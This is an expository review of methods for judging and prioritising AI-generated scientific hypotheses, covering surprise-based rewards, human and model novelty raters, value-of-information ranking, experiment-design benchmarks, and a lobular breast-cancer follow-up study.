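Agarwal and colleagues tested their choice of reward by running AutoDiscovery with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise. The other three were the shares of "yes" answers the model gave when asked repeatedly whether a hypothesis was surprising, whether it was interesting, and whether it was useful.

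Raters then judged 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, from four datasets, with three raters per hypothesis. The researchers recruited the raters through the online service Prolific and required a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences. Raters first stated how familiar they were with the dataset and its field. They then used sliders from 0 to 1 to rate whether each hypothesis was true, interesting, useful to them and useful to science.

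The table gives the average rating of human surprise under each reward:

| Raters' familiarity | Bayesian surprise | "Surprising" | "Interesting" | "Useful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

People were also surprised by about two thirds (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%) of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery found with Bayesian surprise. Asking the model directly what was surprising worked worst.

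The overall figure of 0.67 is odd, because an average over all raters should lie between the highest and lowest subgroup averages. Rounding can't account for the difference, and Agarwal and colleagues don't explain it. They may have combined the three ratings for each hypothesis before averaging. With a majority vote, for instance, three raters who were each independently surprised 64% of the time would produce a figure of 70%. But a majority vote would also lower a figure of 12% to about 4%, and the other overall figures show no such drop. The discrepancy is small compared with the lead of 0.46 over the next best reward, so it hardly affects the comparison.

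As Agarwal and colleagues describe the questionnaire, raters stated their belief in each hypothesis only once, not again after seeing a result. Human surprise therefore presumably means that the rater's expectation differed from AutoDiscovery's verdict. Bayesian surprise rewards something close to this, which gives it an advantage over the other three rewards. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o's expectations resemble those of educated people, but weaker evidence that the findings would surprise a specialist. The raters took a median of 20 minutes for 20 hypotheses, and the eligible degrees didn't include economics or psychology, the subjects of many AutoDiscovery datasets.

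Average ratings of interest and usefulness hardly varied across the four rewards, ranging from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the two words are too vague to guide a search. A less favourable explanation is that people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. The raters may also have been generous to every hypothesis. The study doesn't provide enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

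### How far experts agree

Specialists often disagree about novelty. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed several experts' 1-to-10 ratings of 98 research ideas. Two experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Bao and colleagues compared reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

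How much raters agree depends on the kind of novelty they are rating. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three people rated local novelty, which apparently means difference from a given set of papers, and global novelty, which means difference from the wider literature. The average correlation between two raters was 0.42 for local novelty and 0.14 for global novelty.

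Averaging over more raters reduces this noise. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is

R = k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard, would take about six raters for local novelty and about 24 for global novelty. The usual panel of three reaches about 0.33 for global novelty, so most of the differences between its scores are noise.

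### Language models as judges

Language models can rate thousands of hypotheses in an afternoon, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating scale as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any criterion. The scientists used the whole scale and scored weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. The models also rated hypotheses written by language models as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

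All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones do better in some tests. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six criteria without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, but the test had only ten pairs of reports. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports that its model judge's novelty scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points, about the same as the 1.73-point difference between experts.

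Some of these comparisons favour the model. The judge in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* correlated with human ratings at 0.68 for local novelty and 0.50 for global novelty, far above the correlations between two people. But the model was compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's. By the same reasoning as in the formula above, a fourth person would correlate with that average at about 0.54 for local novelty and 0.22 for global novelty, so the model is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

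Other recent tests are less encouraging. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) asked experts and models which research questions were less obvious. Experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and models agreed with each other 52% of the time, but agreement between experts and models fell as low as 22%. The experts noticed that many generated questions were worded like research gaps but weren't original, and the models may have rated these questions more highly because of that wording.

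Models also still tend to give scores near the middle of the scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas with human novelty scores from 1 to 5, and found that models given the related papers avoided rating ideas "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found much the same pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models' reasons resembled human reasons, but their scores often differed from the human scores.

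These findings are compatible because correlation measures how similarly two judges rank ideas, not how generous they are. A model that scores every idea two points higher than an expert does can correlate perfectly with that expert and still reject nothing. So a good recent model may be useful for sorting a long list of hypotheses, but a novelty score of 7 out of 10 from it means little by itself. Comparing human hypotheses with a model's also requires human raters, at least until someone shows that the newer model judges no longer favour machine-written ones.

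Using a second model to check the first model's ratings has limited value. In *HypoKG* (2026), two model judges scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses, and their scores correlated at 0.84 for testability, 0.77 for novelty and 0.67 for whether a claim was proportionate to its evidence. Judges that learned from similar text can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Training on expert ratings seems more promising. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. In 69% of new pairs, the biology version picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel. But such a model learns current taste and would need retraining as a field changes.

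### Scores and head-to-head comparisons

A judge that gives nearly every hypothesis 4 out of 5 may still be able to tell which of two is better. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring hypotheses one at a time with judging them in pairs. It used HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases from six fields, including biomedicine, finance and accident investigation. Each case begins with a finished document, such as a research paper or an accident report. A language model removes the conclusions and leaves the facts, and the model under test proposes hypotheses to investigate. The cases consist of text, not tables, so the results are more informative about judging hypotheses than about finding them in data.

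The judge, a model called seed-2.0-pro, compared two sets of hypotheses at a time, then compared them again in the opposite order in case position influenced the verdict. A Bradley–Terry–Davidson model turned the verdicts into ratings. It gives each competitor a strength, so that for strengths a and b

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

where θ determines how common ties are. With a = 4, b = 1 and θ = 0.5, for example, A wins 67% of the time, and a tie and a win for B each have a probability of 17%. Separately, the judge scored each set from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria, such as how well the facts supported it and how much insight it showed.

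In the comparisons, the 15 models' ratings spanned more than 360 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top. The scores were close together, and in the scientific fields at least 95% were 4.0 or higher.

The entries also ranked differently in the comparisons than in the scores. Zhong and colleagues included the hypotheses drawn from the original human documents as an anonymous entry. The pool had 31 entries, with each model entered once with a set of analysis techniques and once without. The human-derived hypotheses came eighth in the comparisons but first in the scores, while GPT-5.4 mini without the techniques came 23rd in the comparisons and 13th in the scores. Only three entries had the same rank in both.

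Zhong and colleagues prefer head-to-head comparisons, partly because experts who judged 1,500 pairs produced almost the same overall ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order). In biomedicine the correlation was only 0.53. But the experts were also comparing pairs, so their agreement supports the choice of judge more than the choice of method. Head-to-head comparison separates the competitors better, but it can't show that any of them is good, because a bad hypothesis can still beat or tie with another bad one. It may also favour an elaborate answer over the plain one that researchers had reason to pursue.

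### Probabilities instead of opinions

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. This offers a way to score a hypothesis without asking for an opinion. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested it on 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, the model received the background, the research question and one of 16 candidate hypotheses, of which only one was the paper's own. The score was

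S = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis and p is the probability of each, given the text before it. A lower score means that the model found the wording less surprising. A second version used the model's raw output for each token, before its conversion into a probability.

Seven small open models ranked the paper's own hypothesis first in 33.0% of cases, averaged across the models and both versions of the score. GPT-5, which saw all 16 candidates and had to name the best five in order, put it first in 16.6%. Random guessing would put it first in 6.25%. The best single result, 53.1%, came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, with the raw version of the score. Rajwal and colleagues warn that they picked this result from 14 combinations of model and version after seeing them all. Another model reached 13.5% with the same version.

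They also report that GPT-5 ranked the paper's own hypothesis above a competitor in 37.4% of pairs, which they call worse than a random order. That comparison is misleading because whenever GPT-5 left the paper's own hypothesis out of its top five, their calculation placed it last, behind ten others that GPT-5 hadn't ranked either. Choosing a top five at random would score about 27% under the same rule, so GPT-5 did better than chance.

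The main result may reflect the quality of the writing as much as the science, because experts wrote the published hypotheses and language models assign higher probability to fluent sentences than to awkward ones. The comparison also included only one prompted model, with one prompt, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because the best results came from models whose training data ended before the papers appeared.

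The method gives the highest score to the hypothesis that the model rates as the most probable next text, so even if it works, it doesn't measure novelty. AutoDiscovery instead gives higher scores to results that contradict the model's predictions. The method would probably put textbook relationships at the top if it were used alone to rank hypotheses from a table.

### Ratings before and after the work

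Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether early ratings predict how an idea turns out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea about how to prompt language models. A human expert had written 19 of the ideas and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, were:

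| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before the projects were carried out and lower on every measure afterwards. With 43 projects, the later differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings was. An idea's ratings before and after were mostly only weakly correlated, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was negative.

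The ideas had hardly changed, since the researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. But reviewers now had more information. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would succeed. Afterwards, they could see the results, missing comparisons and computing costs. Some AI proposals had also gained credit for ambitious plans, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages, which the researchers then replaced with automatic evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas affected by this replacement didn't change the conclusion.

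These were research projects proposed by a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may not apply to hypotheses from current agents, though the general problem probably does. The problem is easier to avoid for a hypothesis about a table, because a first test takes minutes instead of 100 hours. Raters can state their expectations before the test, then judge the hypothesis again after seeing the result and the code.

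### Novel, surprising and false

The hypothesis "The drug works only in patients born in winter" is new, surprising and interesting, but almost certainly false. If a chance pattern in data from 400 patients supported it, a rater who saw only the hypothesis and the verdict could not tell that the pattern was due to chance.

A surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. With 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, a significant result raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 50% to 94%, but from 5% to only 46%. A search that favours unexpected positive results therefore selects the ones that most need confirming.

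Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises came from expected relationships that the tests did not find. These results can be valuable, because language models rarely predict the absence of an effect. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers surveyed by Bao and colleagues had predicted no effect, none of the models did. But a test can miss a real effect. If a relationship had a 90% chance of being real and a test with 80% power finds nothing significant, the chance that it is real is still about 65%. In a small subgroup, where the power might be only 30%, it is 87%. If a language model treats "not significant" as "false", the measured surprise will be large, and raters who expected the relationship will also be surprised, even though the relationship is probably real.

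## Choosing which hypotheses to test first

AutoDiscovery can test 500 hypotheses on a table in about eight hours. A clinical trial of one of them could take years, so researchers can't test most of them against evidence from outside the table. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that selection happens twice. A system first divides its computing time among possible analyses, and a bad choice there wastes little. A laboratory then chooses a few of the results to test, and a bad choice there uses up samples, instrument time and staff time. Better reasoning can improve the laboratory's choice, but it can't replace the measurements.

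### Peirce's economy of research

In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), the American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes time, energy and money. He advised testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days to check before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely.

Suppose a quick test takes 3 days and has a 20% chance of confirming its hypothesis, while a slow one takes 30 days and has a 60% chance. If researchers stop as soon as they confirm either hypothesis, they need an average of 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 days when they start with the quick test and 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days when they start with the slow one. The quick test should come first because its chance of confirmation per day is higher (0.2/3 against 0.6/30).

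Peirce gave little weight to how likely a hypothesis seems, because he thought most such judgements were subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases. For example, he would not have spent time testing a man's claim that he could turn lead into gold.

In *On the Justification of Abduction* and other memoirs he outlined in 1902, Peirce added that researchers should prefer a hypothesis they could easily disprove if it were false. He also recommended asking simple questions before complicated ones. For example, one might ask whether a curve has a constant term before fitting a long equation to it. He had already published a mathematical treatment of the subject in 1879, which *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes as an economic model of how scientists select projects.

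### A simple score and its budget problem

The simplest way to combine these considerations is

score = probability × value / cost

where the probability is the chance that the hypothesis is true, the value is what confirming it would be worth, and the cost is that of the test. Suppose that an agent has proposed three hypotheses about the blood-pressure drug. Testing A requires new measurements on stored blood samples, B requires a small trial, and C requires only a search of another hospital's records.

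| Hypothesis | Probability | Value | Cost | Expected value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

C ranks first because testing it takes only 1 unit of the budget, and B ranks above A even though B is probably false. Suppose the budget is 8 units. A researcher who works down the list tests C, can't test B with the remaining 7 units, and tests A instead. The total expected value is 1.8 + 5 = 6.8, with 2 units left over. Testing B alone would have used the whole budget, for an expected value of 10.

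The score measures the return on each unit spent, so it is a good guide when every test costs little compared with the budget. It can fail when one test takes up most of the budget, because buying a cheaper test first may leave too little money for a better one. Mathematicians call choosing the best set of items within a budget the knapsack problem. With three hypotheses, it is easy to check all eight combinations. For a long list, a simple safeguard is to compare the tests chosen by score with the single affordable test that has the highest expected value, and take the better option. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Asking for slightly more money can also help, since a budget of 9 would pay for both B and C, with a total expected value of 11.8.

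Peirce avoids the problem in his own rule for dividing a budget by assuming that researchers can stop a study at any point. In a passage republished online as *Economy of Research* (2004), he advises starting with the most rewarding study, continuing until its return falls to that of the next best, and then pursuing both. This suits a series of small measurements, but a clinical trial stopped halfway may be worth very little.

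Expected value also doesn't measure risk. B has a 90% chance of giving nothing, while the chance that A and C both give nothing is only 5% if they are independent. A large institute with many such projects can accept B's odds more easily than a doctoral student can.

### The value of a refutation

A more basic fault is that the score keeps rising as the probability approaches 1. A hypothesis that everyone already knows to be true gets the highest score possible for its value and cost, even though testing it would teach nobody anything. A refutation also adds nothing to the score, even if it stops a hospital from adopting a harmful treatment.

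The expected value of information corrects both faults by asking how much better a decision would be with the test result than without it:

EVI = Σ P(result) × max E[U | result] − max E[U]

Here U measures how well a decision turns out, E[U] is its expected value, and each maximum is taken over the available decisions. The test has zero value if no possible result would change the decision.

Suppose the hospital can act on each hypothesis or ignore it and, for now, that the test is always right. Acting earns the value from the first table if the hypothesis is true and causes a loss if it is false, while ignoring it earns 0.

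| Hypothesis | Gain if true | Loss if false | Best result without a test | Result with a test | Value of the test | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0 (ignore) | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 5.5 (act) | 10 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.6 (act) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This reverses the order from C, B, A to A, B, C. Without a test, the hospital should ignore A, because a wrong decision would lose twice as much as a right one would gain. It should act on B straight away, because the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5). Testing B is still worth 4.5 (0.9 × 5), because nine times out of ten the test would refute B and save the hospital a loss of 5. With a budget of 8, it is now best to test A and C, which are worth 5.2 together, instead of B.

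Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the value falls to 3.5 for A, about 2.3 for B, and exactly 0 for C. After a negative result, C would still have a 65% chance of being true, so the hospital would act on it whatever the result, and even a test that costs only 1 unit would be a waste.

### Importance for theory and for action

The table values a test by its effect on a practical decision, but a hypothesis can also matter for later research. *Economy of Research* measures that value by how much trouble the knowledge saves in learning more. Whether the drug works only in patients with impaired kidneys matters mainly for action, since doctors could use the answer without understanding why it is true. Learning whether the drug works by making the kidneys remove more salt matters more for theory, because even if the answer didn't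 change any prescriptions, researchers could use it to choose which of twenty related drugs to study next.

A common measure of importance for theory is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about which explanation is right. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores experiments by information gain divided by cost, and gives 0 to any experiment that exceeds the budget. For a hypothesis with probability p, a perfect test gains

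−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The information gain is 0.69 nats for A and 0.33 for both B and C. Dividing by cost puts C first, then A, then B, which is a third ranking of the same hypotheses. The formula depends only on uncertainty, so B and C get the same information gain even if their consequences differ. DeBardeleben gives the example of a rare event with grave consequences, which may deserve attention even if studying it would reduce uncertainty only modestly. A research group therefore has to decide which kind of importance matters to it before it can choose a ranking.

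### What current systems count as cost

AutoDiscovery ranks its hypotheses by surprise. Each hypothesis uses one unit of its budget, however long a follow-up would take, and the system's reward doesn't account for laboratory prices, the number of patients needed, delay or ethics. DeBardeleben reports that human experts chose which proposals from Google's Co-Scientist, a system that debates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, received laboratory time.

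Choosing experiments to distinguish between hypotheses is older than language models. King describes Adam, a robot he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. *LLM-AutoSciLab*, the agent tested on altered laws of physics, similarly looks for experiments for which its current hypotheses predict different results.

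Costs appear more often in benchmarks, but there the designers usually set the prices and the agent only has to read them. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) includes sample size in its budgets. It allows

16σ² / δ²

measurements for each controlled comparison, where σ measures the noise and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With σ = 10 and δ = 5, that is 64 measurements, and halving δ raises it to 256. A scripted procedure identified the true causes in 98.7% of episodes on the basic budget. Six language models, with at least five times that budget, did so in 16 of 48.

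*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of effects that take years to develop. It uses artificial health databases of 54,000 people in which a few of 2,941 proteins cause heart disease. An agent can buy a virtual cell experiment for $150,000 or a virtual "knockdown", which simulates reducing a protein in a living animal, for $400,000. The prices are only meant to make the knockdown clearly more expensive. The cell experiment can't detect the slow effects, so it sometimes provides no useful information. Agents had $0, $450,000 or $2 million to spend, and the middle budget paid for either one knockdown or three cell experiments.

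Over 540 episodes, Claude Opus 5 scored best, with 40 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 35. Both found 64% of the true causes on average, but no agent reliably recognized proteins that only looked causal. The scoring rewards agents for identifying when they need an experiment. The existing data can't distinguish some pairs of proteins, and an agent gets up to 17.5 of 25 points for reporting this but none for picking the right protein without testing it.

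None of these systems estimates ethical limits. Such a limit probably works better as a condition every test must meet, much as *Designing Informative Actions* treats the budget, than as a penalty weighed against a hypothesis's value. With a penalty, a valuable enough hypothesis could outweigh the harm of withholding treatment from patients who need it.

### Autonomous Science Bench

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests agents using published laboratory experiments. It has six campaigns, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent receives a few measured examples and a large pool of possible designs, such as enzyme variants or metal alloys. It orders measurements in batches and sees the results of each batch before choosing the next. The results are recorded laboratory values in five campaigns and come from a model of the experiment in the sixth.

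The budget covers at most 11% of the pool. In the biosensor campaign, for example, the agent can measure 30 of 677 designs, in three rounds of ten. To pass, it has to meet two requirements:

- *Discovery:* it must have measured enough good designs, which for the biosensor means 21 of its 30.
- *Learning:* it must deliver a program that ranks designs it could never order, with the best ones near the top.

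Wen and Liu ran ten combinations of model and software three times on each campaign, and 51 of the 180 trials passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, while no other combination passed more than 44%. Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery requirement, 34 missed only the learning requirement, and 66 missed both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 often ranked designs well but chose the wrong ones to test. In one trial on enzyme variants, it found 195 good designs, which was enough to pass, but they belonged to only 142 families instead of the required 175 because it had used much of its budget on near-copies.

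Early choices mattered most when the budget was small. In the successful biosensor trials, an average of 70% of the designs in the first batch were good. The unsuccessful trials reached that rate only in the last round.

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, was also the most expensive. Its 18 trials cost $190 in total, compared with $7 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which passed 28% of its trials. In a real laboratory, this difference would probably be small next to the cost of the measurements, since the enzyme campaign alone involves 384 measurements.

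Six campaigns are a small sample, and the models may have been trained on the published data. Each campaign also has a fixed goal and treats all measurements as equally expensive. The campaigns therefore test how well an agent searches for good designs, but not whether it can tell a valuable question from a trivial one.

### Openhagen Worlds

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) uses invented problems so that no agent can remember the answer. Its 27 types of problem range from logic puzzles to simulated chemistry. In the easiest version of one type, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent may run five tests to find it, each on any mixture of samples. The agent succeeds only if it halves the number of possibilities with each test (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1).

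Lorup accepted a difficulty level only if it required real reasoning. A scripted "oracle", which tracks the hypotheses that still fit the evidence and picks the experiment that best divides them, had to solve at least 75% of trial problems. Lorup rejected the level if the best plausible strategy without such reasoning solved more than 25%, or if specific shortcuts solved more than 35%.

To separate the difficulty of choosing experiments from that of interpreting them, Lorup also ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and used the oracle to interpret the results. This solved 98–100% of the problems about distinguishing chemical mechanisms, so the difficulty there lies in interpreting the results. It solved only 2–28% of the problems about guessing a hidden rule for triples of numbers, so for those the agent has to choose its tests well.

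On 84 of the harder problems, the oracle solved 79. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 when its reasoning at each step was limited and 57 at maximum effort, so much of its lower score came from the limit. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85%, though it ran in different software. The oracle's lead was largest in campaigns of eight or more linked stages, where it solved 13 of 14, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 and DeepSeek solved 7. In these campaigns the agent can no longer see older results, so it has to decide what to write down. With its normal reasoning limit, DeepSeek solved 96% of the five-stage contamination problems but 6% of the eight-stage ones.

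Openhagen Worlds gives every correct answer the same reward, so, like Autonomous Science Bench, it does not test judgement of value. Its readings can be noisy, but *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests more directly how agents handle noise. It gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, using real data on two proteins and one artificial dataset. On the artificial data, three of the models used 75–94% of their measurements to retest candidates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often relied on a single lucky reading. All five ended with a slightly worse candidate than a simple fixed rule did. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose its amount of retesting after seeing which setting worked best, and the models had no tools. The three models that retested most did so less when they were given a list of untried candidates,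 so they had apparently run out of new candidates to propose.

### Can a model's estimates support a ranking?

Every score in this section needs probabilities and values, which a language model will supply on request. One objection is that these numbers are too unreliable to decide how a laboratory spends its money. For instance, GPT-4o failed to retain its initial belief when the developers of AutoDiscovery asked it to weigh new evidence. Scoring hypotheses by the probability of their wording doesn't solve this, because Rajwal and colleagues tested only whether such scores pick out the hypothesis that experts had pursued, not whether that hypothesis is true. Model ratings of usefulness are no more reliable as a basis for assigning values.

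Scoring errors distort the top of the ranking more when the list is long. Suppose that 500 hypotheses are equally worth testing, but the model's scores are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The top hypothesis will score about eight times higher than a typical one purely because of error. Sorting by score therefore tends to put overrated hypotheses first.

Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see when the decision changes, can show whether such errors matter. In the first example, with a budget of 8, B is the best purchase as long as its probability is above 0.068. The estimate was 0.1, so a model that is wrong by a factor of two could reverse the decision. It would take more than 200 tested hypotheses to tell reliably whether a model's estimates of 10% should be 10% or 5%, and few laboratories have that many on record. But if a model overrates every hypothesis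 by the same factor, the order by probability × value / cost stays the same. Rough estimates are good enough if plausible errors don't change the ranking. Otherwise, the analysis shows researchers which estimate to improve.

Experts can also judge for themselves how valuable it would be to confirm each hypothesis. That value depends on what patients, doctors or other scientists need, and a model has no special access to that. A coarse scale of 1, 10 and 100 would often be enough. Experts disagree with one another too, but they can defend their values and answer for the spending. The price and duration of a test are usually easiest to check, because laboratories have price lists and records of how long earlier tests took. This supports Peirce's advice to run cheap tests first when the probabilities are mostly guesswork.

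Ranking hypotheses cannot protect against a mistake that all the estimates share. If every proposal about a drug assumes that it acts through the kidneys, they can all look plausible and still all be wrong. DeBardeleben therefore wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. Peirce similarly thought that new research money should mainly go to new fields.

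Suppose that a laboratory with a budget of 80 sets aside 20%, or 16 units, for hypotheses that the model rates as unlikely. That pays for two tests as expensive as B. If the model's estimates are accurate, the laboratory gives up some expected value. But if it chooses these tests at random from the low-rated hypotheses, it also learns how often the low ratings are wrong, which it could never learn by testing only the high-rated ones.

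## Use on research datasets and what follow-up found

A few research groups have tested agents' hypotheses beyond the original table, on new patients, in a laboratory or in a live experiment. The most detailed account, on breast cancer, comes from Ai2, which develops AutoDiscovery, and the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle.

### An unguided run and a guided one

Most breast cancers are ductal. Invasive lobular carcinoma, the second most common type, makes up 10–15% of cases and tends to grow in single-file lines of cells. Doctors have generally considered it "immune cold", meaning the immune system hardly responds to it, and several immunotherapy trials have excluded it.

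In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues gave AutoDiscovery the breast-cancer data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that researchers have studied for more than a decade. The table covers 1,097 patients and includes tumour type, treatment, survival, mutations and gene expression (how active each gene is).

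In the first run, AutoDiscovery received only a basic description of the data. It tested 100 hypotheses, and the model's belief in 27 of them rose, but the team judged none of these clinically useful. A breast-cancer physician who specializes in immunotherapy then commented on 26 of the 27 (the other was a duplicate). The comments were 1 to 47 words long and took about four hours. AutoDiscovery used them in a second run.

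| | Unguided run | Guided run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses generated | 100 | 500 |
| Duplicates removed | 11 | 15 |
| Belief rose | 27 | 108 |
| Followed up with new evidence | 0 | 1 |

Many of the 108 hypotheses were textbook biology. The model's highest final belief was in something specialists have long known, that lobular tumours often have alterations in the gene CDH1. The team therefore looked at the 13 hypotheses for which belief had risen by more than 0.2. They set aside the top two as not immediately actionable and chose the third, that the genes PDCD1 and CD274 are more active in lobular tumours than in ductal ones with the same hormone-receptor and HER2 status.

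These genes carry the instructions for the proteins PD-1 and PD-L1. PD-L1 activates PD-1, which restrains T-cells, the immune cells that can kill tumour cells. Some immunotherapy drugs work by blocking one of these proteins. High activity of both genes suggests that T-cells have reached the tumour but something is restraining them.

Majumder and colleagues credit the physician's comments for the better second run. They may be right, but the second run was also five times as long. If a lead worth following up appears on average once in 500 hypotheses, a run of 100 will contain none about 82% of the time. The physician's specialty may also have steered the search towards immune genes. A second unguided run, of 500 hypotheses, would have distinguished between these explanations for about $100 in computing.

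### What the new evidence tested

The team first looked for the pattern in METABRIC, a separate collection of more than 2,000 breast cancers. Few of these were lobular, so they compared only the largest subtype, with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. Both genes were more active in the lobular tumours:

| Gene | Median, lobular | Median, ductal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDCD1 (PD-1) | 5.54 | 5.48 | 0.034 |
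| CD274 (PD-L1) | 5.51 | 5.45 | 0.032 |

The pattern recurred in new patients, but it was weak. Such values are normally base-2 logarithms, so a difference of 0.06 probably means about 4% more activity. Neither result would pass a Bonferroni correction, which requires p below 0.025 for two tests, but both would pass Benjamini–Hochberg.

The laboratory work used a staining method that shows several proteins in the same slice of tissue. The 12 lobular tumours contained significantly more T-cells with PD-1 than normal breast tissue did. A standard clinical test had detected PD-L1 in three of the tumours, but the staining method, which is more sensitive, showed many T-cells with PD-L1 in five of the other nine.

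The staining is direct evidence that T-cells are present in and around some lobular tumours. But it doesn't test the original hypothesis, which compared lobular tumours with ductal ones, because the team stained no ductal tumours. Tumours of either type might well contain more T-cells than healthy tissue.

### The same pattern in 2018

Du, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had already reported the pattern in *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* when Bishop (2026), in *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, presented it as something that researchers had failed to notice for years. The 2018 team compared 159 lobular and 311 ductal tumours of one common subtype, luminal A, in The Cancer Genome Atlas, and used METABRIC as their validation set. The genes for PD-1 and PD-L1 were more active in the lobular tumours, and 53% of these had a strong immune profile,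 compared with 27% of the ductal ones. The team also suggested that immunotherapy might help a subset of patients.

Majumder and colleagues cite this study and describe their contribution more modestly than the headline. They say they extended the pattern to other subtypes of lobular cancer, found it without looking for it, and examined actual tumours. The extension is based on few tumours, since only two of the 12 stained were triple-negative (without hormone receptors or excess HER2) and four were HER2-positive.

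The model had initially rated the hypothesis unlikely, even though a published paper already supported it. AutoDiscovery's surprise score therefore measured how far the result departed from the model's initial estimate, not whether the finding was new to the literature. Encouragingly, specialists had found the same pattern by a different route, so the agent was picking up something real in the data.

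The older study also adjusted for a confounder, the share of cancer cells in each tissue sample. Lobular cancer cells grow in thin lines, so a sample tends to contain fewer of them and more of everything else, which could make immune genes look more active. Du and colleagues confirmed that the lobular samples contained a smaller share of cancer cells, but the immune differences remained after the adjustment. AutoDiscovery's hypothesis, as worded, adjusts only for hormone receptors and HER2.

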